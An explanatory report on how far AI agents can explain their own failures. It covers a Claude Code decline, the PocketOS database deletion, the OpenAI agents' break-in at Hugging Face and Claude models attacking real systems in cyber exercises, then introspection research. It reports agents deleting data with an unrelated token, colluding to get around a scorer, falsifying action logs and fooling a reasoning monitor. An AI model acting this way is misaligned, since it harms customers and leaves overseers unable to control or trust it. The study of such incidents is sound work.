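Other users insisted that Claude rushed its work even at high effort. Cherny asked them for session identifiers, and one of them, JamesSwift, sent five. About five hours after the first reply, Cherny reported having read all five transcripts. Telemetry showed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't responsible. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number for the payment company Stripe's software and a list of packages, while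 the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated.

This is more direct evidence than anything in Claude's report because it matches particular errors with the reasoning on the same turn. But it is a small sample from one dissatisfied user, and Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning had gone well. One user found that his suggestion restored Claude to its earlier level but used up tokens faster. JamesSwift also tried it and soon sent in more bad sessions.

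According to Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*, the model evaluates each request and decides whether to think and how much. So the model itself apparently skipped the reasoning on the turns that Cherny examined. If JamesSwift had asked it why, it would still have had little evidence to base an answer on, because those turns contained no reasoning text for it to reread.

Several users asked how this fit with Cherny's earlier reply, and why the GitHub complaint was still closed. Another pointed out that Cherny had received new data since that reply.

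### The three causes in the postmortem

On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's explanation that Anthropic had lowered the default effort because users felt Claude consumed too many tokens. Nine days later, Anthropic admitted to mistakes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, writes that the company had first implied that users were largely to blame and later presented some of the changes as benefiting them.

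According to the postmortem, the complaints came from three changes to the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | In force | Overlap with Claude's data, which ended April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Four weeks |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | One week |
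| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 – 20 | None |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons, and more reasoning takes more time and tokens. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort, so the company made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and in April the company restored the higher default.

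The deletion bug came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Anthropic's servers discard their cache of a conversation after a period of inactivity, so someone who returns after more than an hour has to wait while the servers process everything again, which also uses up part of their allowance. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by removing Claude's older reasoning once. New reasoning was then supposed to accumulate as usual.

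Instead, Claude Code removed Claude's earlier reasoning again on every turn until the session ended. If Claude wrote one block of reasoning per turn, then ten turns after the break it should have had about ten blocks to look back on, but the bug left it with one. It could still see its edits and commands, but not its reasons for them. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost the reasoning for that work too. Anthropic thinks this explains why Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing the cache, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits so fast.

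A user who asked "why did you do it that way?" in such a session was asking about reasoning that Claude had written but no longer had. Claude could have looked at the edit and suggested a sensible reason, as a colleague could, but it might not have been the original one. Anthropic published no examples of such answers.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. An unrelated internal-only experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, as did a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic didn't specify whether this was the display change Vanik had complained about. If it was, the change may have protected many users from the bug.

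The length limit is the only cause that Claude could have read word for word. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to write too much. The limit on final replies had an exception, "unless the task requires more detail", so a model that read the line could reasonably have called it harmless. Anthropic's engineers had also thought it harmless, having tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

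They changed their minds only after they removed lines and retested, which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The figure is rough because Anthropic blamed the line "in combination with other prompt changes" and didn't publish the size of the test. But neither Claude nor the people who wrote the line recognized its effect from seeing it.

### How far the two accounts agree

| Claude's claim | Anthropic's account | Mark |
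|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse | The postmortem agrees, for some users | Confirmed |
| It read fewer files before editing | No mention | Not addressed |
| Its reasoning had shrunk by about two-thirds by late February | Cherny named adaptive thinking as a change that would have affected this | Partly confirmed |
| The hiding of reasoning text was tied to the decline | Cherny wrote that it changed only the display | Contradicted |
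| The amount of reasoning varied with server load | No hourly figures | Not addressed |

InfoQ gives both documents too much credit when it writes that the symptoms in the report "align closely with the three causes Anthropic identified". The length limit didn't exist until two weeks after Laurenzo's complaint. The deletion bug overlapped with the last week of data, and from March 24 the user interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, about twice as often as in the preceding weeks. But interruptions had already been rising for a month. If Claude had known to look for the bug, it could have tested for it by comparing sessions left idle for over an hour with the rest.

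The remaining cause, the lower default effort, coincides with the worst part of the data, but it affected only people who hadn't chosen a setting. If Vanik had effort at maximum throughout March, none of Anthropic's three causes can explain what happened in those sessions between March 8 and March 25, when the stop hook fired about ten times a day.

The postmortem doesn't explain the decline in February either. The earliest cause it identifies dates from March 4, when Claude's reading had already fallen by more than half. Adaptive thinking, the new model, Vanik's changing workload and the small baseline are all obvious candidates. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, although Cherny had blamed it for invented answers two and a half weeks earlier and said that the model team was looking into it. Anthropic may have found that it wasn't a general problem. If so, that was worth mentioning,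 especially as the company told Nolan that it had documented the causes "in full".

Some users doubted that Claude Code's harness caused the trouble. One had used Claude since December through a different coding tool, which had hardly changed, and said the models had still become "unusable". Another saw the same behaviour in GitHub's Copilot. A fault confined to Claude Code and related products would not explain these reports. But they are anecdotes, and others on the same thread had noticed no decline, particularly those who made Claude research and plan before it edited. One commenter pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem.

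Running the same tasks on Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking on and off, and on the model before it, could have tested this. A Hacker News user asked noxa for a similar comparison, between a subscription and direct paid access to the model, but nobody seems to have published one.

InfoQ lists two further complaints that the postmortem doesn't cover. Claude Code uses Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, for some tasks more often than users expect, and this appears only in its detailed logs. One Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic removed the length limit. That user wrote a script to counter the resulting bad habits and got better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script also made Claude reread its sources, so the improvement may have had little to do with brevity.

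Anthropic's stated motives were to reduce delays and save users' allowances. A commenter quoted by InfoQ thought "latency" was a convenient excuse for cutting costs. Anthropic has denied that it changed the effort setting because of a shortage of computing power, but it also told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. Outsiders can't determine the motive from the postmortem, nor could Claude have determined it from session logs.

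Rajesh Jethwa, an engineering executive whom LeadDev quotes, noted that the postmortem came roughly seven weeks after the first change. Claude's report contained mistakes, but it had given Anthropic measurements of a decline three weeks before the postmortem.

### Asking Claude and giving Claude the evidence

Claude explained its failures in several different ways that spring, and the evidence it had to work with differed each time.

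Vanik's logs contain admissions that Claude made while working. After one correction it replied, "That was lazy and wrong," and said that it had been trying to "dodge" a problem in a code generator. In its later report, Claude describes such remarks as the model recognising its own poor work and calls them "unprompted", although each one followed a complaint from the user. Anyone could check in the code whether the fix was wrong, but laziness is a motive, like the Replit agent's panic, and in the report Claude prefers to explain the poor work by too little reasoning.

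The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude directly about the decline. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported on April 16 that Claude blamed changes in Anthropic's settings, which it said had "objectively reduced default thinking depth across all surfaces", including the chat website. It added that the most extreme stories of "secret nerfing", or deliberate weakening, went too far.

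Claude was partly right, since Anthropic had lowered the default in Claude Code. But "all surfaces" was wrong about the effort setting, because the postmortem doesn't list the chat website among the affected products. Anthropic had also restored the higher default nine days before the article appeared. Axios doesn't give Moorhead's question or say whether Claude had searched the web. Cherny's posts and thousands of complaints were public by then, so Claude could have assembled the answer from them. It couldn't have learned from a chat window alone which defaults applied to Anthropic's other products, and the word "objectively" makes the claim sound more authoritative than it was.

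Claude did much better on the GitHub report, for which it had thousands of session logs. Although it wrote in the first person throughout, it was examining records rather than recalling what it had done. A model from another company or a patient human could have counted the same reads and edits. Claude got the cause wrong because the logs showed the reasoning text disappearing on certain dates but contained nothing about Anthropic's reasons, its source code or its other changes.

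Anthropic's engineers later reran the company's Code Review tool on the proposed changes that had introduced the deletion bug. When they gave Claude the code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 missed it. Opus 4.7 had never worked under the bug, because Anthropic fixed it six days before releasing that model. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that had worked under it, but that experience didn't help it find the bug.

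The test was small, covering only one bug. The engineers already knew which changes were faulty, and Anthropic didn't report how often Opus 4.7 flags bugs in working code. Still, the company considered the result good enough to start letting the tool read additional code repositories during reviews.

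## Agent incidents investigated in 2026

Claude wrote its report on Claude Code from months of session logs. The agent that deleted a small company's data in April 2026 explained itself in a few paragraphs, which the company's founder published without the log. After two larger sets of incidents that year, investigators could also read what the agents had written while acting.

### The PocketOS deletion

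PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The hosting company Railway stored the data.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that held the data. It used a token, which works like a key, from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

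The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer had everything back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on April 30 that Crane also said the data had been restored.

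When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. It quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't requested, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

The rule doesn't quite fit, because deleting a Railway volume isn't a command in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent argued that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentions, which is a fair reading of the rule's purpose. But it quoted no rule for two of the four failings it listed: not understanding what it was doing and not reading Railway's documentation. Crane wrote that the rules were consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and his own project's instructions. He didn't print the full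 set, so readers can't check how many the agent broke.

The agent also did not mention the token. Taking it from an unrelated file was arguably the agent's worst decision, and that step was probably still in its context when Crane asked.

Crane and Railway both described causes in the platform that the agent didn't mention:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What the token allowed | Everything, as all Railway tokens did | Everything, but narrower tokens existed |
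| How deletion worked | At once, with no confirmation | At once by this route, though the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| Where the backups were | In the deleted volume | Some only looked unavailable, and Railway kept others offsite |

A narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Railway has since added the delay to the route the agent used. Abdelwahab also conceded that the easiest token to create on Railway was one with too much access. Crane's complaint was therefore largely fair, even if narrower tokens existed.

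Crane had relied on Railway's documentation about backups, which he quoted as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Reading this might have made an agent hesitate before the deletion, but afterwards it would have led the agent to tell Crane, wrongly, that his data was gone. The PocketOS agent did call the deletion irreversible, much as the Replit agent had in 2025, but its mistake is easier to excuse because Railway itself still couldn't tell Crane more than 30 hours later whether recovery was possible.

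Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab later said the system had worked as Railway designed it, receiving a valid token and carrying out the request as it would for any automated script.

Abdelwahab also wrote that the agent had "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something else. A valid request doesn't show why an agent sent it, so this explanation presumably came from Crane's post, and Crane had got part of it from the agent. The agreement between the two companies therefore adds little evidence beyond the agent's own account. Reasoning text from just before the deletion might have shown whether the agent thought it would affect only staging, but Crane didn't publish any.

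### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators did get to read that kind of text after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software, and had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and around 700 joined the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

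OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

METR had two main sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning text. OpenAI initially provided only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later calculated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to read it. To test whether the new set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board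 and looked for their authors. It traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to an agent.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. It based this partly on a review of transcripts from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and labeled each agent's apparent reason or reasons.

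| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to name one main reason, it chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or transcripts in about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely and thought the two reasons were often hard to separate, since an agent might look for old transcripts to study the scorer.

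The agents' earlier conduct is better evidence. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer for any task, so most had little need to steal one. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained the wrong way. They spent much of their later effort on getting around this check. OpenAI had never switched it on, and METR's understanding is that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers.

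OpenAI gives a different motive in its technical report, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treating the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to steal those solutions. The two accounts overlap, since 89 of the 100 agents had some interest in solutions or transcripts. But the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions won't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI also writes that the agents completed their objectives, while METR found that they never achieved their main one, a general way past the scorer, during the period it studied.

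Before its investigation, METR argued that such inquiries should establish the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, The Decoder reported. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded training, so only OpenAI has explained where the motives came from.

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting into parts of a system they weren't supposed to use. This behaviour had become more common over part of one training run behind the research model. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to collaborate through an official tool taught them to improvise their own channels. The agents had no record of either cause, but they could at least suspect a third, that many tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

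These are mostly correlations, and OpenAI reported no model trained without the faulty rewards. In one deployment experiment, using the system prompt and harness from its Codex product could reduce the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI called the result preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the prompt or the harness helped, because OpenAI changed both together.

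Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on another part of OpenAI's account. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. This is damaging for OpenAI to admit, and the agents' transcripts couldn't have revealed it.

Nobody questioned the research model afterwards. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but METR used it to analyse the transcripts and doesn't mention interviewing it about its part in the attack. The Hugging Face case therefore has plenty of reasoning recorded at the time, but no later explanation to compare it with.

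### Claude models questioned after break-ins

A set of incidents at Anthropic has both a developer postmortem and the models' own accounts. Anthropic has described four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

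In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning text. Anthropic later withdrew its explanation, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the evidence was clear enough for the model to read correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

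Anthropic also edited the evidence in the original transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from points within it. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks, so this result counts heavily against the model's stated reason.

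When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it sometimes admitted that its actions might have had real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent, so asking only once could have produced either an admission or a denial. It was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 gave more useful answers. It had tested at length whether its surroundings were real and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Eventually it realised its mistake and stopped. When questioned, it acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased. Its decision to stop looks less reassuring because the model carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

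Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This result supports the explanation in the model's reasoning.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, although the company published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

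### Reasoning at the time and explanations afterwards

An agent writes its reasoning before it knows the outcome or what anyone will ask. The PocketOS agent explained itself to a customer whose data it had just destroyed, and a contrite answer was the obvious one. One of the Hugging Face agents, by contrast, was already taking part in the attack when it wrote that this was "outside intended scope" but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That text would have contradicted any later claim by the agent that it thought the attack was allowed.

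Reasoning text can also preserve information that an agent has lost. Some of the Hugging Face agents were reset to an earlier state, while their messages stayed on the board. METR found one that came across its own messages and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them, so it could only have guessed if asked why it had sent them.

An agent can be wrong about causes even while events are happening. The agent that started the main message board saw others posting there and apparently concluded that they had all discovered the idea at the same time. METR traced the messages and found that this agent had inspired the others.

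Models also don't write down everything that influences them, and experiments have measured how often they leave out a cause. The reasons they do write down may be justifications for something they would have done anyway, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the related argument that a harmful action alone can't establish a bad motive, because the model may have had an innocent reason. The Mythos 5 case suggests that an innocent reason in the transcript needs testing too.

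An agent's action log may itself be unreliable. Because the Hugging Face agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some learned to make the log show a false command or result. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though every case it noticed was a small and obvious test. OpenAI, however, wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may have been describing different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. The agents showed little sign of falsifying their reasoning, and some wrote celebratory remarks in it when a fake result worked. In those cases, the reasoning was a more accurate record of what had happened than the log.

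There is often so much text that another model has to interpret it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make the deception clear, yet a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent suggested that it might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

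Anthropic used the transcripts of its three main incidents to test a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole incident as a simulation.

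## Experiments on whether models can report the causes of their behaviour

Anthropic tested Mythos 5's explanation by editing old transcripts and checking whether the model still attacked. In a planned experiment, researchers create the cause of a behaviour themselves, or measure it inside the model, and then ask the model about it. They can then check whether its answer is right without relying on a company's postmortem.

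### Habits learned in training

Models can learn to predict their own behaviour, sometimes better than other models trained on the same data can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations, then trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' responses. The first models predicted more accurately, which suggests they were not relying on the training data alone. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

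A model could predict its own behaviour by simulating itself, working out what it would say and then describing that. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) report in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critical look at the evidence for self-knowledge in models, that Binder and colleagues accept this possibility. Simulation would still be useful. A sycophantic model with this skill might correctly predict that it would praise a bad business plan, although it couldn't say why. The skill came from training on this particular task, so an ordinary chatbot may not have it. The models that Song and colleagues asked about their own temperature had no such training and did no better than an outsider.

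Another experiment came closer to testing whether models can report the causes of their behaviour. Singh and colleagues describe work in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort examples using several features, each with a randomly chosen weight. The models then reported those weights accurately.

Training a model to use random weights in its decisions is a good test of self-report, because the model can't learn those weights from what people have written. Suppose researchers train a model to choose flats with a weight of 0.7 on a balcony and 0.2 on a short commute (invented numbers). If the model reports these weights correctly, it must be drawing on the effects of this training. Plunkett and colleagues note that the model may be recalling a stored fact about itself rather than observing its decision as it makes it.

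But the model in this example can report only that balconies weigh heavily in its choices, not that they do so because a researcher's computer produced the number 0.7. If someone asked where the preference came from, the model might answer that outdoor space is good for people's health, which would sound sensible but be false.

Reporting a disposition is different from reporting its origin. A model's answer depends on its weights, its context, and chance. If two different training runs produced identical weights, the resulting models would answer in the same way, so no answer could show which run had taken place. Real training runs never match exactly, and each may leave small traces, but nobody seems to have shown that a model can identify a reward used in training from such traces.

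GPT-4o could have become too agreeable because of its thumbs-up reward or because human raters enjoyed praise. The self-report "I agree with people too easily" would have been accurate in either case, but OpenAI would still have needed its training records to determine the cause.

Any model trained after OpenAI published its goblin explanation may be able to repeat it correctly, as could a person who had read the post. A correct answer is therefore not enough to show that a model can detect the causes of its own behaviour.

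Researchers have studied models' knowledge of their own habits as a topic in its own right since January 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models are aware of behaviours they have learned. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) is one of the follow-ups. The risk-seeking models mentioned earlier are also part of this research. A model may still not mention every habit it has, because training can strengthen a rule while making the model less likely to report it.

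### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how it does this. The researchers built a stand-in for the model that replaced its artificial neurons with about 30 million "features", and followed which features influenced which others. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9.

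The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. This is the standard school method, but the trace showed the two parallel calculations instead. The researchers also traced the conversation in which they had asked for the explanation, in case the different wording had changed Claude's method, and found the same features.

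Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate ones people have written. Its method of adding developed during training without anyone describing it, so nothing made the explanations match the method.

They also checked that the last-digit feature affects Claude's output. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active in some surprising places, including citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and Claude apparently predicts that year by adding 36 to 1959, numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

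The study can't show how often Claude's explanations are wrong. Its method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The stand-in model also differs somewhat from the real one.

Some textbook explanations may be right. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin", and the researchers found an intermediate step for Texas. When they swapped it for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". So if Claude had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would have matched at least part of its internal computation. It would also have sounded just as convincing as the one about carrying the 1.

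The Replit agent may have learned from human writing to give "panic" as its explanation, since people often blame panic for a rash act. Claude likewise learned from human writing to say that it carries the 1 when it adds numbers.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes worse cases. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

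The research may also help explain the Replit agent's confident mistake about rollbacks. By default, Claude declines to answer a question when it lacks the information, but recognising a familiar name can switch that default off. If Claude recognises the name but has no other information about it, it may invent an answer. "Rollback" is a familiar term in software, and the agent, which ran on a Claude model, probably had very little information about Replit's version. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has traced how the agent produced its answer.

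### Concepts placed inside a model

This evidence leaves open whether a model can ever notice something inside itself that isn't in the text. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, tested this directly in experiments from October 2025.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text that the model has already written. Finally, the model must register the state as its own, not merely produce a word that the state has made likely. Lindsey did not test the last condition directly. Claude's report on Vanik's logs would fail the third condition even if it were accurate, because Claude got its information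 by reading.

The experiments work on activations, the numbers that a model calculates as it processes each token. Lindsey asked Claude to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded the activations just before it answered. He then subtracted the average activations for other words:

*v*(dust) = *a*(dust) − average *a*(other words)

The remaining list of numbers, or vector, represents "dust" specifically. Lindsey added a multiple of it to Claude's activations at one layer of the model while Claude answered a different question. In the prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might be injecting "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success if Claude answered coherently, said yes before using the concept word, and named the right concept.

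Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. Lindsey also varied the test on Opus 4.1:

| Test of Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected, and the prompt explains that this may happen | About 20% success |
| No injection, same prompt | 0 false alarms in 100 trials |
| Concept injected, and Claude asked only if it is experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggest awareness |
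| Random numbers injected at high strength, with the explanation | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |

The first two results together are hard to dismiss, since a model that was guessing would have raised some false alarms. But the model still usually failed. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied noticing anything and then wrote, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The other two results matter more for product failures. A user who asks why Claude has got worse doesn't first tell it what kind of interference to look for. A server fault is unlikely to add a distinct concept like "dust" to the activations. It would probably look more like random numbers, which Claude seldom noticed even at a strength well above the one that worked best for concepts. When it did notice them, the words it named followed no pattern.

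Claude's yes-or-no answers to the question about anything unusual were a poor guide too. It said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. Suppose, generously, that a server fault were as noticeable as an injected concept. When Anthropic's misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, the chance that a "yes" came from an affected request would have been

(0.008 × 0.42) / (0.008 × 0.42 + 0.992 × 0.20) ≈ 1.7%

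In the worst hour, when the share was 16%, the same calculation gives about 29%, so most of the users who heard Claude agree that something was wrong would still have been on a healthy server.

One of Lindsey's tests resembles the token-selection bug of August 2025. He inserted "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude, when asked about it, called the word an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to Claude's activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as its own. Claude therefore seems to have compared the word with what it had been about to write, as Llama apparently did in the work by Asvin G. and Lindsey. It would probably have the same trouble with a plausible second choice.

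When Claude says it didn't mean to write a word, it still hasn't identified where the word came from. A researcher inserted "bread", but as far as Claude could tell, the word could just as well have come from a sampling error.

Misrouted requests would be even harder to detect afterwards. The conversation stores text, not activations, so when the user sends another message, the servers either reuse cached activations or recalculate them. If a healthy server recalculates them, any distortion from the faulty server is gone, and even a model that could read its own activations perfectly would find nothing wrong.

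### Replications and a sceptical test

Several teams repeated Lindsey's experiment in 2026 on open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested Qwen-32B with 24 combinations of framing and background information. The model detected between 0.3% and 39.9% of injections, depending on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found more consistent results across prompts in Gemma3-27B and the much larger Qwen3-235B, so sensitivity to the prompt may depend on the model.

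When a model says it detected no injection, its answer may also reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself. *Latent Introspection* cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lindsey had seen hints of this in versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing. Some did better than the released versions, but others often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. Models that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, showed no ability to detect injections once he allowed for false alarms.

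*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that wording made a big difference. Some detection remained after its controls, but noticing an injection was separate from knowing what it was. Singh and colleagues summarise the claim this way: models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. That is much less useful to someone investigating a failure than Lindsey's best examples, in which Claude gave the right word.

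Singh and colleagues then tested whether models detect the injection itself or only that their state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model that could detect only unusual states would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

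Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could both tell injections from ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But when they had to choose between "injection" and "nothing", they also labelled the gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With this option, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen mostly answered "nothing". Gemma-3-27B also passed the two-answer test but failed the three-answer one.

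This result counts against the hope that models can at least identify causes in their context. The strange instruction was in the prompt, where the model could have quoted it, but the model often blamed interference with its "mind" instead. Such a model might tell a user that a fault caused by its system prompt came from a problem on the servers.

The experiment doesn't prove that these models lack introspection, and Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach them to tell the two apart. They couldn't run it on the Claude models Lindsey tested, because only Anthropic has access to their activations. Those models may do better. But a model that merely detects oddness could give the same answers as one that monitors its own states, so accuracy on Lindsey's test can't distinguish them.

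In their other experiments, a model has to predict a label that researchers have calculated from its activations. In one version, the prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome, and the model has to predict how strongly each "belief" registers inside it. Each belief has three possible labels. Llama 3-70B got 46% right for the belief it started with, and Gemma 3-27B got 48%.

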